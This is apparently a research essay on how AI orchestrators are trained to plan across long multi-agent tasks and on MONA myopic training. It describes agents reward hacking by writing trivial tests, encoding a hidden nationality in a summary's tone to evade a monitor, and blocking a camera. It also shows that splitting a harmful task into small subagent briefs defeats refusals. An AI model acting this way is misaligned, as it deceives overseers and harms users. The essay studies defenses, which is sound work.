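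These figures all describe what training rewards. A model may be rewarded for results a thousand steps away and still be bad at planning for them.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi's orchestrator

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 papers, systems and benchmarks, and names Kimi as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding products delegate work, but according to Zhang they haven't disclosed whether they train models to delegate. Moonshot has published the reward it used to train Kimi, but nobody has independently reproduced the training run.

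The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, defines the reward for one attempt at a task as

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The term r_perf rewards the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights on the last two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, after which only the final result counts.

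The Kimi Team added the temporary reward terms to address two training failures. In the first, serial collapse, the orchestrator settles into doing the whole task itself even though it could delegate. Feedback on delegation is late and noisy, so an orchestrator that delegates badly at first may never discover that delegating well would work better. The reward for starting subagents encourages it to delegate. But this reward can lead to the second failure, spurious parallelism, a form of reward hacking in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The reward for finished subtasks is meant to discourage this.

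To illustrate how the terms interact, suppose both weights are 0.3 early in training, r_parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator starts many subagents, and r_perf is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Attempt | Reward early in training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Starts twenty pointless subagents, none finishes, wrong answer | 0.30 | 0 |
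| Sets ten sensible subtasks, nine finished, wrong answer | 0.57 | 0 |
| Sets ten trivial subtasks, all finished, wrong answer | 0.60 | 0 |
| Works alone, correct answer | 1 | 1 |

The reward for finished subtasks makes the sensible division worth more than the pointless one, but the orchestrator can still earn that reward by setting trivial subtasks, which are even easier to finish. In this example, it can do so until the weights reach zero.

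The fading weights also affect how far ahead the orchestrator plans. It earns r_parallel just for starting a subagent, and r_finish depends on events within a subtask. Only r_perf depends on the outcome of the whole task. The Kimi Team's schedule therefore starts with some rewards for nearby results and ends with only the reward for the final outcome.

Moonshot froze the subagents throughout training, running them on earlier versions of the model. Training treated their reports like search results or any other outside information. A final answer, right or wrong, doesn't show which subagents worked well, so it would be hard to divide the credit among them. With frozen subagents, all the credit goes to the orchestrator. To save computing power, Moonshot began with small models as subagents and moved to larger ones later.

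The tasks also encouraged delegation. The Kimi Team wrote prompts that required searching many independent sources or following several lines of reasoning before combining them, and set limits that a single agent could hardly meet. None of the prompts included an instruction to work in parallel.

Kimi's published training objective has no discount factor. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. If the average is 0.5 and an attempt earns 1, the algorithm makes the orchestrator's choices in that attempt more likely, and it credits the opening brief with the same +0.5 as the final answer. This amounts to setting γ to 1 until the end of the task, so γᵏ is also 1 and the task's outcome counts at full weight, however long the subtasks are.

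### Critical Steps and the length of Kimi's tasks

Adding up every agent's steps would exaggerate how long a task is when many agents work at the same time. The Kimi Team uses a measure called Critical Steps, which follows the slowest subagent in each stage:

Critical Steps = sum over all stages of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the billing orchestrator needs two stages. In the first, it takes one step to start three subagents. One copies the customer table in 20 steps, another rewrites the late fees in 30, and the third rewrites the invoices in 50. Only the longest subagent run counts, so this stage has 1 + 50, or 51, critical steps. In the second stage, the orchestrator takes one step to start two subagents that compare old and new invoices, one in 25 steps and the other in 40. This stage has 41 critical steps. The total is 92 critical steps, although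 the agents took 167 steps between them.

If the orchestrator splits the invoice work into two halves of 25 steps each, the late-fee subagent becomes the slowest in the opening stage. That stage falls to 31 critical steps and the total to 72. Splitting the customer table instead would change nothing, because the other subagents would still be waiting for the invoices. The Kimi Team limits training and testing by critical steps rather than total steps, which gives the orchestrator a reason to shorten the longest branch instead of just starting more agents. The month of side-by-side running might count as a single step, in which case the limit gives the orchestrator no reason to avoid the wait or plan for it.

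Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (the launch post, not the technical report of the same title) gives the step limits used in testing. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps and each subagent at most 100. If the orchestrator used its last step to answer, it could start up to 14 groups of subagents one after another, for a chain of about 1,400 subagent steps. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the orchestrator and each subagent had at most 100 steps.

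These are maximums, and typical tasks may be much shorter. The launch post describes swarms of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, or 15 calls per subagent if a swarm reaches both limits. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes the later K2.6 version, with up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls, or about 13 each. The K2.6 orchestrator still oversees the work in 15 steps, so it directs far more work with each decision than its predecessor, but most of the growth seems to come from running more subagents in parallel. Having 300 subagents each spend a few steps looking up YouTube creators doesn't require planning far ahead.

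The published results are consistent with this reading. K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with a swarm and 60.6% as a single agent. But a single agent that discarded its context when it grew too long reached 74.9%, so a simple fix for the context window produced most of the gain without any delegation. The swarm also raised scores from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, and from 41.6% to 58.3% on an in-house test whose tasks suit parallel work. On WideSearch it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. All of these figures come from Moonshot, whose guide to K2.6 gives much lower BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for a swarm, without explaining the difference.

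Kimi's training rewards the orchestrator for the task's final outcome, but the tasks Moonshot describes consist of many parallel subtasks and finish within minutes or hours. They provide little evidence about how well the orchestrator would plan a migration that takes three months.

### Prompted and trained orchestrators

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most orchestrators still depend on prompts and hand-written rules. The developer takes a general-purpose model and explains in the prompt how to divide work, as Anthropic did for its research system. This can be very effective. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator could only delegate a subtask or finish, so serial collapse was impossible. It wrote each subagent's instruction and selected its context, tools and model. With Gemini 3 Flash and no additional training, the system solved 80% of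 the tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistance, on the first attempt, compared with 66% for the best competing system using the same model.

Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned an orchestrator on examples of expert delegation, and its success on GAIA improved by 11.51%. This training makes the model more likely to repeat each expert decision and doesn't reward it for later results. As with evhub's imitation proposal, the model can still produce long-range plans, because the expert it copies may have been planning for the end of the task.

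Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tie each decision directly to its later consequences. Their orchestrator proposes a milestone, writes a plan for it, hands the parts to subagents and reads the results before proposing the next milestone. During training, the procedure returns to a chosen decision, keeps everything before it, tries alternatives and runs each one to the end of the task. It then scores the decision by how many of these runs reach a correct final answer.

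The score allows for the small number of continuations. It is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of attempts, if every success rate was equally likely beforehand. With four continuations the score works out as follows:

| Correct final answers out of four | Score for the decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
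| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.996 |

A milestone that makes a correct answer possible thus earns most of the available reward with its first success, and further successes add less. Liu and colleagues also reward decisions that lead to lower costs than the alternatives, and plans that are complete enough to run. Like Moonshot, they train only the orchestrator. The gains were modest for such an elaborate procedure. Their method beat the strongest alternative on each of seven benchmarks by between 0.7 and 3.8 points.

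The final reward arrives only after several subagents have finished, so Feng and colleagues supplement it with feedback on individual briefs, drawn from the subagents' requests for changes. If a subagent reports that its subgoal was ambiguous, the model judges whether the brief was at fault and writes a suggestion for improving it. Training then moves the orchestrator toward the decision it would have made with that suggestion. Requests caused by the user changing the requirements halfway through don't count against the orchestrator. The method improved the success of small orchestrator models by an average of 10.0% relative to other training methods.

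Each research group measured these gains by comparisons within its own system. Across systems, a model trained for orchestration is not necessarily a better orchestrator. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, with the same framework and the same choice of subagents for every model. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer problems itself, and the framework hid part of the task from it. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, at 50.49, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.51. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained for orchestration, came ninth with 32.81.

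Kimi did keep one habit that its training would explain, which was running more subagents at once than any other model. Qwen3.5 also ran many at once, so Moonshot's rewards may not be the whole explanation. Running the most subagents didn't save Kimi the most time. Gemini 3 Flash saved more with a moderate number, because it arranged the work so that agents waited less and repeated less work. Kimi was among the better models at finding the causes of system failures and at a treasure hunt that required delegation, though no model scored above about 10 on either. It was weak at tasks that required combining the subagents' results, which was also the hardest part for most of the other models.

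SwarmBench doesn't settle whether prompting works better than training. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 to delegate without disclosing it, and Kimi learned in a different harness with different subagents. The results do suggest that some of what an orchestrator learns is specific to the system it learned in. Stronger general models may also put more of the solution into the briefs, which would raise their scores even if they weren't especially good at long-range planning.

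An orchestrator that is only prompted can also have a long horizon. Over several rounds, Ruan and colleagues had a model read the records of whole runs, along with their success and cost, and propose changes to the orchestrator's prompt. This improved success on GAIA by 3.03% and cut the average cost by 18.5%. Gao and colleagues extracted lessons from earlier runs and put them into the orchestrator's context, which improved its performance on several kinds of task. Both procedures select instructions by how whole tasks turn out, without changing the model's weights, much as a developer does by hand when rewriting a prompt after each project that ends badly.

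### Has long-horizon planning moved to the orchestrator?

The claim that long-horizon planning has moved to the orchestrator means both that the orchestrator plans for the whole task and that the subagents no longer do.

There is good evidence that orchestrators plan far ahead. An orchestrator decides what happens next and who does it, and Moonshot, Liu and Feng all train theirs on the outcome of the complete task, though a developer could instead reward each delegation according to an overseer's approval. Orchestrators can plan far ahead even while making few decisions, because each decision can cover dozens or hundreds of steps. The evidence is weaker for commercial orchestrators whose developers don't disclose how they train them, although those systems also have to divide and order the work.

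The evidence that subagents no longer plan far ahead is much weaker. They are frozen during the orchestrator's training, but the developer can use a different model for them later. The Kimi Team describes the subagents in its tests as based on K2.5, the model that went through the orchestrator's training. If they run on the finished weights, every subagent has whatever the orchestrator learned about planning for the end of a task. It would then be too strong to say that long-range planning has moved to the orchestrator, since both levels could have the same planning habits, with only the orchestrator in a position to use them fully.

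How much an orchestrator changes also depends on who or what did the planning before. A single agent doing the whole task already planned many steps ahead, and dividing its work between an orchestrator and subagents leaves that number of steps about the same. The change is large, however, for the engineer who wrote forty briefs herself, because a program now does the planning she did.

An orchestrator can follow a long plan even though developers often restart it, as Cursor does at the start of each cycle, because the plan can be saved in files. Restarting does help against drift, and it limits what an orchestrator can carry forward in its context window. But if the billing orchestrator restarts every night, the next morning's run can still read that both databases must stay up until the 30th, and carry on. The same holds formally in the options framework, where a policy that depends only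 on the present situation can still maximise rewards hundreds of steps ahead, as long as the situation contains the information it needs.

A restart removes any intention that the orchestrator never wrote down, but the new run has the same weights and reads the same files, so it may well form the same intention again. To shorten its planning horizon reliably, the developer would have to change what training rewards, or remove the plan and its traces from the files. Removing them would also make the migration hard to finish.

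Another objection is that the orchestrator's plan is ordinary text. Users of K2.6 can watch the task list, the stated reasoning, the tools and websites in use, and each subagent's progress. This is an advantage over planning that leaves no trace outside the model's weights. But the text may cover much less than the orchestrator's planning horizon. Liu and colleagues' orchestrator writes a plan for one milestone at a time, because the next one depends on the results, while its training scores that milestone by the final answer. Someone reading the plan would see that the customer table comes next, but might not learn that the orchestrator chose it because similar choices in training had led to success much later.

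The strongest objection is that planning for a user is different from having lasting aims of one's own. A travel agent can plan a customer's trip a year ahead without caring where the customer goes. Similarly, an orchestrator may plan a quarter-long migration without having any aims that extend past the switch-over. Kimi's reward gives this view limited support. The score is final once the task ends, so training gives the orchestrator no direct reason to prepare for later tasks. Researchers first became interested in myopia because they worried about deceptive models with aims that outlast a task, and a long plan for a user isn't evidence of such aims.

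Limiting an orchestrator's planning to the end of its task is a weak safeguard when the task is long. Even with no aims of its own, an orchestrator with three months of work ahead has reasons to keep its permissions and budget and to avoid interruptions, because losing either or being interrupted would make the task more likely to fail. Selection among whole agents, as in Krueger and colleagues' population-based training, could also lead orchestrators to plan past the end of a task, for instance if a developer kept whichever orchestrator left customers' projects best prepared for the next job.

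The benchmarks can't show whether an orchestrator plans only to answer the user's question or also to achieve something beyond it, because either kind could score 78.4% on BrowseComp. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give an orchestrator the chance to sacrifice part of the present task for an advantage in a later one, and see whether it did so more often after training on whole tasks than before.

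## Whether an orchestrator can be trained to be myopic too

Moonshot and others reward an orchestrator for the outcome of the whole task, which gives it a reason to plan through to the end. A developer could instead score each assignment as soon as the orchestrator makes it. But most assignments in a long project are useless on their own. Copying the customer table doesn't help the billing firm until other agents have rewritten the code that reads it, so an orchestrator that learned only from immediate results would have no reason to start there.

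Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The method, developed at Google DeepMind, rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model and may look any distance ahead, but must score the step without seeing what it led to.

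### What MONA changes in the objective

Write sᵢ for the situation at step i and aᵢ for the action the agent takes there. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the model to choose the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected value of [γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA adjusts it to maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This formula is the same as setting γ to 0 and replacing all the later rewards in the brackets with that estimate.

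The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are useless without each other. An agent might weaken a test at one step and exploit it at the next. If later rewards don't count toward the earlier step, the reward from the exploit doesn't reinforce the weakening.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states this precisely, using a diagram with arrows from each action to the situation it produces, and from there to later situations and rewards. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could raise its score by controlling that thing. In the diagram, this means a path runs from the action, through the thing, to a reward that counts toward that score. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, they reach only the present situation, the immediate reward and the present approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by arranging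 later situations or by making the overseer more likely to approve later steps. It still gains by making a bad step look good to the overseer now.

The theorem is about what training rewards, so a model could still set up a hack by accident or from a habit it already had. Farquhar and colleagues say they have no guarantee against this, even with perfect optimisation.

### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three artificial settings. Within each setting, both methods used the same rewards for the same steps and differed only in how many earlier steps each reward could reinforce.

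In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and the code earned reward for the share of tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

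In an interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's co-authors, Filan (2025) asked why MONA should prevent this, since a trivial test is still correct and a score for correctness gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably also had some preference for thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was a fair imitation of a human who can't evaluate tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. The team never ran the version that rewards only correctness. So MONA removed the reward for weak tests, but either the scoring model's preference or the agent's initial tendencies kept the tests reasonable.

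In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

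The MONA agent reached roughly that score. The ordinary agent exceeded it while almost never triggering the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with the same figures, it emphasized how little money was left. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

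The third setting was a 4×4 grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for double the reward. With a neural network as the agent, ordinary training ended with this hack in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Heath (2026) reports these exact rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data that DeepMind released and without repeating the full training. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

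### When approval depends on results

An overseer could easily get this wrong by checking how things turn out before approving. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan setting. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned the hack, writing summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, even though that model was never trained to cooperate.

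The lesson applies to any accurate forecaster. If the overseer consults a prediction market about each summary, traders who notice the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will approve the summary without learning why. The overseer has to understand how a step helps before approving it, even when the forecast of the final score is accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval in the grid from a policy that already solved the task. Real overseers have no such policy, so Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended and hacked behaviour. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs were also short, with at most 3,072 training steps against about a million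 in the original, and most results came from a single run. They show that learned approval can be too weak to teach the task, but they don't establish what it would do with more training.

Neither team trained an orchestrator. The closest attempt was an auction game between two agents, which Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but the agents ended up bidding honestly under both methods.

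### Judging assignments before their results arrive

For the billing orchestrator, the natural step is one brief. An overseer reads the brief and the state of the project, and scores the brief before the subagent starts. Training then treats a migration of forty briefs as forty separate one-step tasks.

Suppose the orchestrator writes a brief for the agent that will compare old invoices with new ones. It can ask for a sample of every kind of account, or only of accounts that customers paid on time, where late fees never come up. The developer later rewards the share of compared invoices that match. As in the programming experiment, approval counts for a tenth as much as the later result:

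| Accounts in the comparison | Approval for the brief | Later reward for matches | Total under ordinary training | Total for this brief under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every kind | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Only those paid on time | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

The overseer gives the same scores in both cases. It doesn't need to suspect a trick, only to find the narrow sample a little less useful. Ordinary training still favours the narrow sample, while MONA favours the broad one. If the overseer doesn't care about coverage and gives both briefs 0.07, MONA favours neither, and the choice depends on the orchestrator's initial habits, which is Filan's worry again.

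If the overseer waits for the comparison to finish and approves according to the matches, the narrow sample wins, as it did under ordinary training. Moonshot's frozen subagents are in much the same position as the frozen loan officer. The orchestrator can learn which briefs push them toward high-scoring results, so freezing them doesn't stop it from planning through them.

MONA is a training method, so its overseers would have to work for the developer, not the billing firm. If training used 10,000 practice migrations of forty briefs each, and a person needed five minutes per brief, reviewing them all would take over 33,000 hours, or about seventeen years of full-time work for one person. A developer would almost certainly have people judge a sample and train a model to judge the rest, which would raise Heath's problem again.

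The other drawback is weaker performance, because in practice the orchestrator would miss good ideas that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder until the game was over. Missing such ideas probably wouldn't matter in a billing migration, but it might in a research project. They prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the true long-term value of each action under that policy. They also prove that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the true value under the expert's policy. Both results assume an overseer who knows those values exactly.

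Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in January 2025 not to use MONA yet, arguing that agents were too weak and the stakes too low. In July 2026, agents that were mostly investigating a scorer attacked Hugging Face, which makes that argument harder to defend.

### How long one step is

MONA removes the incentive to plan beyond the present step and does nothing about planning within it. Everything therefore depends on what the developer counts as a step. With forty briefs in five milestones and thirty subagent steps per brief, the choices look like this:

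| One step is | Judgments per migration | Subagent steps covered by each judgment |
|---|---|---|
| One brief | 40 | 30 |
| One milestone | 5 | 240 |
| The whole migration | 1 | 1,200 |

If one milestone contains both the invoice comparison and the late-fee rewrite, an orchestrator rewarded per milestone can choose an easy comparison and gain reward from it within the same step. If the step is "migrate the billing system", the immediate reward is the result of the whole project, and MONA differs from ordinary training only in using the overseer's expectations about what happens afterwards. A developer could truthfully call this orchestrator myopic even though it would plan three months ahead.

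Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward, or a response from the environment that it could react to. By this definition, an orchestrator that writes its entire plan as a script and runs it has taken one step, however many subagents the script starts. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that one long step is easier to evaluate than an equally long series of short ones, because the series can branch at every response. This advantage is smaller for the scripts in Claude Code, which contain loops and branches of their own. They also warn that very long or high-impact single steps are very hard to evaluate.

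They advise making the step no larger than what the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. The second condition is hard to apply. In a version of the grid where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, agents could look further ahead without finding the hack, because the hack took more steps. A developer who doesn't know the hack can't work out how many steps it takes, and has to guess low.

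Small steps have a drawback too, because an overseer who sees one brief at a time needs to know the plan it belongs to. The brief that starts the month of side-by-side running looks wasteful to anyone who doesn't know about the switch-over. In arguing for small steps, Lindner told Filan that ten steps offer far more ways to fool an overseer than one, and that a long run can take the agent into situations people don't understand, where they start trusting the number over their own judgment. That seems right to me for reviewing code or briefs, but the argument doesn't establish how short is short enough.

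### Ngo's objection to forecasts

Filan also put to Lindner an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. An overseer who predicts how useful a step will be has to imagine what comes next, and the imagined future can mislead the overseer just as a real one can. Ngo's example is an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest of the book, which is propaganda for AI. If the imagined book persuades the overseer, or just looks likely to sell, the overseer approves the first paragraph. Training then reinforces a long manipulative plan, even though it rewards only single steps.

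An overseer might not be able to imagine a manipulative book in enough detail to fall for it, but that overseer also couldn't foresee the details that make a good plan work, or reward the steps that prepare for them. Forecasts detailed enough to train a very capable planner may also be detailed enough for the manipulation to work.

There is a mathematical version of this worry. Take any approval function M and define a new reward

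R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · (the highest M available in the next situation)

Rearranging this gives M as the present reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, which is the definition of optimal long-term value. An agent that maximises R over the whole task therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises M a step at a time. Setting γ to 0 in training doesn't make an agent's behaviour short-sighted if the approval already accounts for long-term value, and the agent may well learn to reason about the distant future to predict what the overseer will approve of.

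But the equivalence holds only while the agent can't influence the overseer, and that influence is much of what people worry about. Suppose the orchestrator could use its early briefs to win the overseer's trust and get lenient scores later. An agent that maximises R over the whole task would gain from this, but a MONA agent wouldn't, because later scores don't count toward the reward for earlier briefs.

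Another reply to Ngo's objection depends on people being better at rejecting a bad proposal than at listing bad outcomes in advance. An agent rewarded for matching invoices could get a perfect score by deleting every account that doesn't match. Few overseers would approve a brief that proposed this, though someone who thought of it beforehand could also penalise it in the outcome reward. People probably are better at rejecting bad proposals for a billing migration, since the engineer knows what a sensible brief looks like without simulating the quarter. Ngo's objection is much stronger for work that nobody has done before, because the overseer would need to know more than the agent it trains.

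### Building a forecast from short judgments

Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to produce such an overseer. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model help with harder questions in the next round.

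Suppose the question is whether the orchestrator should start the invoice comparison now. The person might ask one copy which kinds of account the sample leaves out, another how many customers pay late, and another what has to happen before the old database is switched off. Each copy can ask further copies its own questions. With five questions each and three levels of copies below the person, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125, or 156 short judgments. At ten minutes each, that is 26 hours of thought about a single brief. Once the model has been trained to reproduce the result, it can give it in a single step.

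Amplification resembles an orchestrator with subagents, but its training target is different. Kimi's orchestrator learns from whether the final result was right, while in amplification the model learns to match an answer that a person and some helpers put together, and no score depends on whether the migration succeeded. At its best, the method would give the overseer more foresight than any person has, while every piece would stay small enough for a person to check and no part would be rewarded for steering the project toward a high score. It would also escape Ngo's dilemma, because the overseer would stay ahead of the agent.

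The foresight comes from people's skill at dividing questions and combining answers, which the model then extends. This requires a great deal of computation, and mistakes can accumulate. If each of the 156 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%. A careful person would cross-check the answers that matter, which could raise that figure considerably but would add more questions. Some judgments may also not be divisible into smaller questions. The objection to evhub's proposal applies here too, since the model may plan as far ahead as the tree of questions it imitates.

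### Separating proposals from choices

Eric Drexler's open agency model splits planning into roles instead of trying to make one planner safe. Some AI systems propose plans, others assess them, and people choose which to pursue. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks, and people can compare new proposals as results come in.

When a city buys a bridge, design firms typically compete, independent engineers check the designs, the council picks one, and a contractor builds it. The bridge may take ten years, but no single agent has to want it built and control every step toward it. Drexler's strongest point is that a system can provide long-range planning as a service without also having the power to act on the plan. A proposer can think about the whole quarter and then stop. If it hides a flaw in its plan, the flaw has to get past assessors that gain nothing from helping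 it and can compare the plan with a rival that lacks the flaw.

For the billing firm, three systems might each propose a way to reach the next milestone, and two others might assess each proposal. Over five milestones, the engineer would receive fifteen plans and thirty assessments, and make five choices. If one plan runs both databases for a month and another switches over at once, she sees both options and their assessments, whereas a lone orchestrator might have mentioned only one option.

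Producing the extra plans takes little work compared with carrying them out. Delay is a bigger problem, since plans need revising as results arrive and every revision would wait for the engineer. If she chooses only at milestones, an orchestrator with a horizon of about 240 subagent steps has to direct the eight briefs in between. The proposers, the assessors and the engineer then share the long-term planning for the quarter, and she needs to understand enough to choose well.

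The developer also has to train the proposers. If a proposer earns reward when its plan turns out well, it learns to plan for outcomes just as Kimi's orchestrator does, although it has fewer ways to act on what it learns. If it earns reward when the engineer picks its plan, it learns to write plans that she picks, which is a single-step hack that MONA doesn't prevent. The assessors are supposed to catch this, but in the loan experiment Farquhar and colleagues found that a change of tone was enough to sway a model that had no part in the scheme. Assessors therefore need training to resist persuasive plans, and preferably shouldn't be copies of the model that wrote the plans.

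## What is lost when a task is divided among subagents

Like MONA's overseers and Drexler's assessors, the agents themselves can judge only what they get to read. A subagent learns about the project mainly from its brief, and the orchestrator learns about the work mainly from its subagents' reports. The billing orchestrator knows that real customers will pay these invoices and that the firm will switch off the old database at the end of the quarter, but its brief to the late-fee subagent may mention neither. When the subagent finishes, it reports thirty steps of work in one paragraph.

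Developers want agents to compress what they pass to each other because this keeps each agent's context window small. But an agent often can't tell which details the other will need.

### Purpose missing from the brief

Some of the clearest evidence comes from computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 hand-written tasks in which every instruction is harmless but following it leads to harm. In 159 tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing site that the user takes for a real one. In the other 141, an ordinary-looking action causes the harm, such as forwarding a document that contains confidential passwords.

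Each system attempted every task three times, and Ding and colleagues counted the task as harmful if any run ended in concrete harm. Opening a phishing site didn't count, but entering personal details there did. This rule makes the rates higher than the chance of harm in a single run. An agent with an independent one-in-three chance of doing harm in each run would have a rate of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

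By this measure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm on 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone. Ding and colleagues then made it a subagent in CoAct-1, a framework in which an orchestrator writes subtasks and an operator carries them out on the screen. With GPT-5 as the orchestrator, the rate was 92.7%. It was still about 90.7% with Sonnet in both roles, so the change of orchestrator explains little of the rise. The step limits may explain some of it. Sonnet had 15 steps per task when it worked alone, whereas CoAct-1 allowed up to five subtasks of five steps each, which left more steps to finish something harmful.

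However, the timing of the refusals suggests a loss of information. When Sonnet worked alone, nearly all its refusals came at the first step. In CoAct-1, nearly all refusals came from the orchestrator before it delegated anything, and Sonnet hardly ever refused as the operator.

To find out why, Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused at the first step when alone, but that CoAct-1 had failed to refuse in all three runs. They then gave Sonnet different versions of the instruction:

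| What Sonnet received | Tasks that ended in harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 12 of 43 | 27.9% |
| The orchestrator's full list of subtasks | 34 of 43 | 79.1% |
| An instruction reconstructed from that list | 37 of 43 | 86.1% |

Sonnet had the whole list in front of it, so the orchestrator's wording of the pieces was enough to cause the problem. Someone asked to send customers their July invoices has a reason to notice that the amounts have doubled, but would have less reason to look at the amounts if asked only to open a file, select the rows and press a button. Sonnet also couldn't restore the warning by working out what the user had wanted. When it reconstructed the instruction from the list and the first screenshot, that version led to harm about as often as the list did.

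The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size, which probably won't carry over to other tasks because Ding and colleagues chose these 43 for the contrast between the two setups. They reran Sonnet on the original instruction, which is why its rate was 27.9% and not zero, but the subtasks came from an orchestrator that had gone ahead every time.

Dividing the work doesn't always make a system more harmful. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model that never explicitly refused a task, did harm on 95% of the tasks when working alone and on about 83% with Sonnet as its orchestrator. An orchestrator with some safety training can reduce the harm done by a subagent that has none. But when Sonnet was the subagent, its safety training had very little effect, because the briefs contained almost nothing for it to react to.

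### Smaller subtasks and weaker checks

If the orchestrator is the main safeguard, how finely it divides the work matters. Ding and colleagues tested this on 80 tasks drawn from those on which CoAct-1 had done harm in at least one of three runs. The operator always had 20 steps in total, but the researchers varied how many it could take per subtask. The orchestrator, again GPT-5, adjusted the size of its subtasks to match.

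| Step limit per subtask | Briefs per task | Tasks the orchestrator refused | Tasks the operator refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

The orchestrator stopped 15 of the 80 tasks when it wrote one brief for the whole task, but only 5 when a limit of two steps led it to write ten, even though it could have refused at any of them. Ding and colleagues attribute this to what the orchestrator has to write down. A single brief might tell the operator to log in to a bank and transfer money, which is the kind of instruction that triggers a refusal, while one of ten briefs might only tell it to type a username. With larger subtasks, the orchestrator also sometimes replaced a harmful subtask with a safe one or stopped before an irreversible step, which it never did with the smallest subtasks.

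Dividing a task more finely therefore adds checkpoints but makes each one less informative, and in this test ten checks caught less than a single check did. This complicates the advice from Farquhar and colleagues to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate, because a step can also be too small to evaluate. If the harm lies in how the steps combine, an overseer who reads only about the username has nothing to object to.

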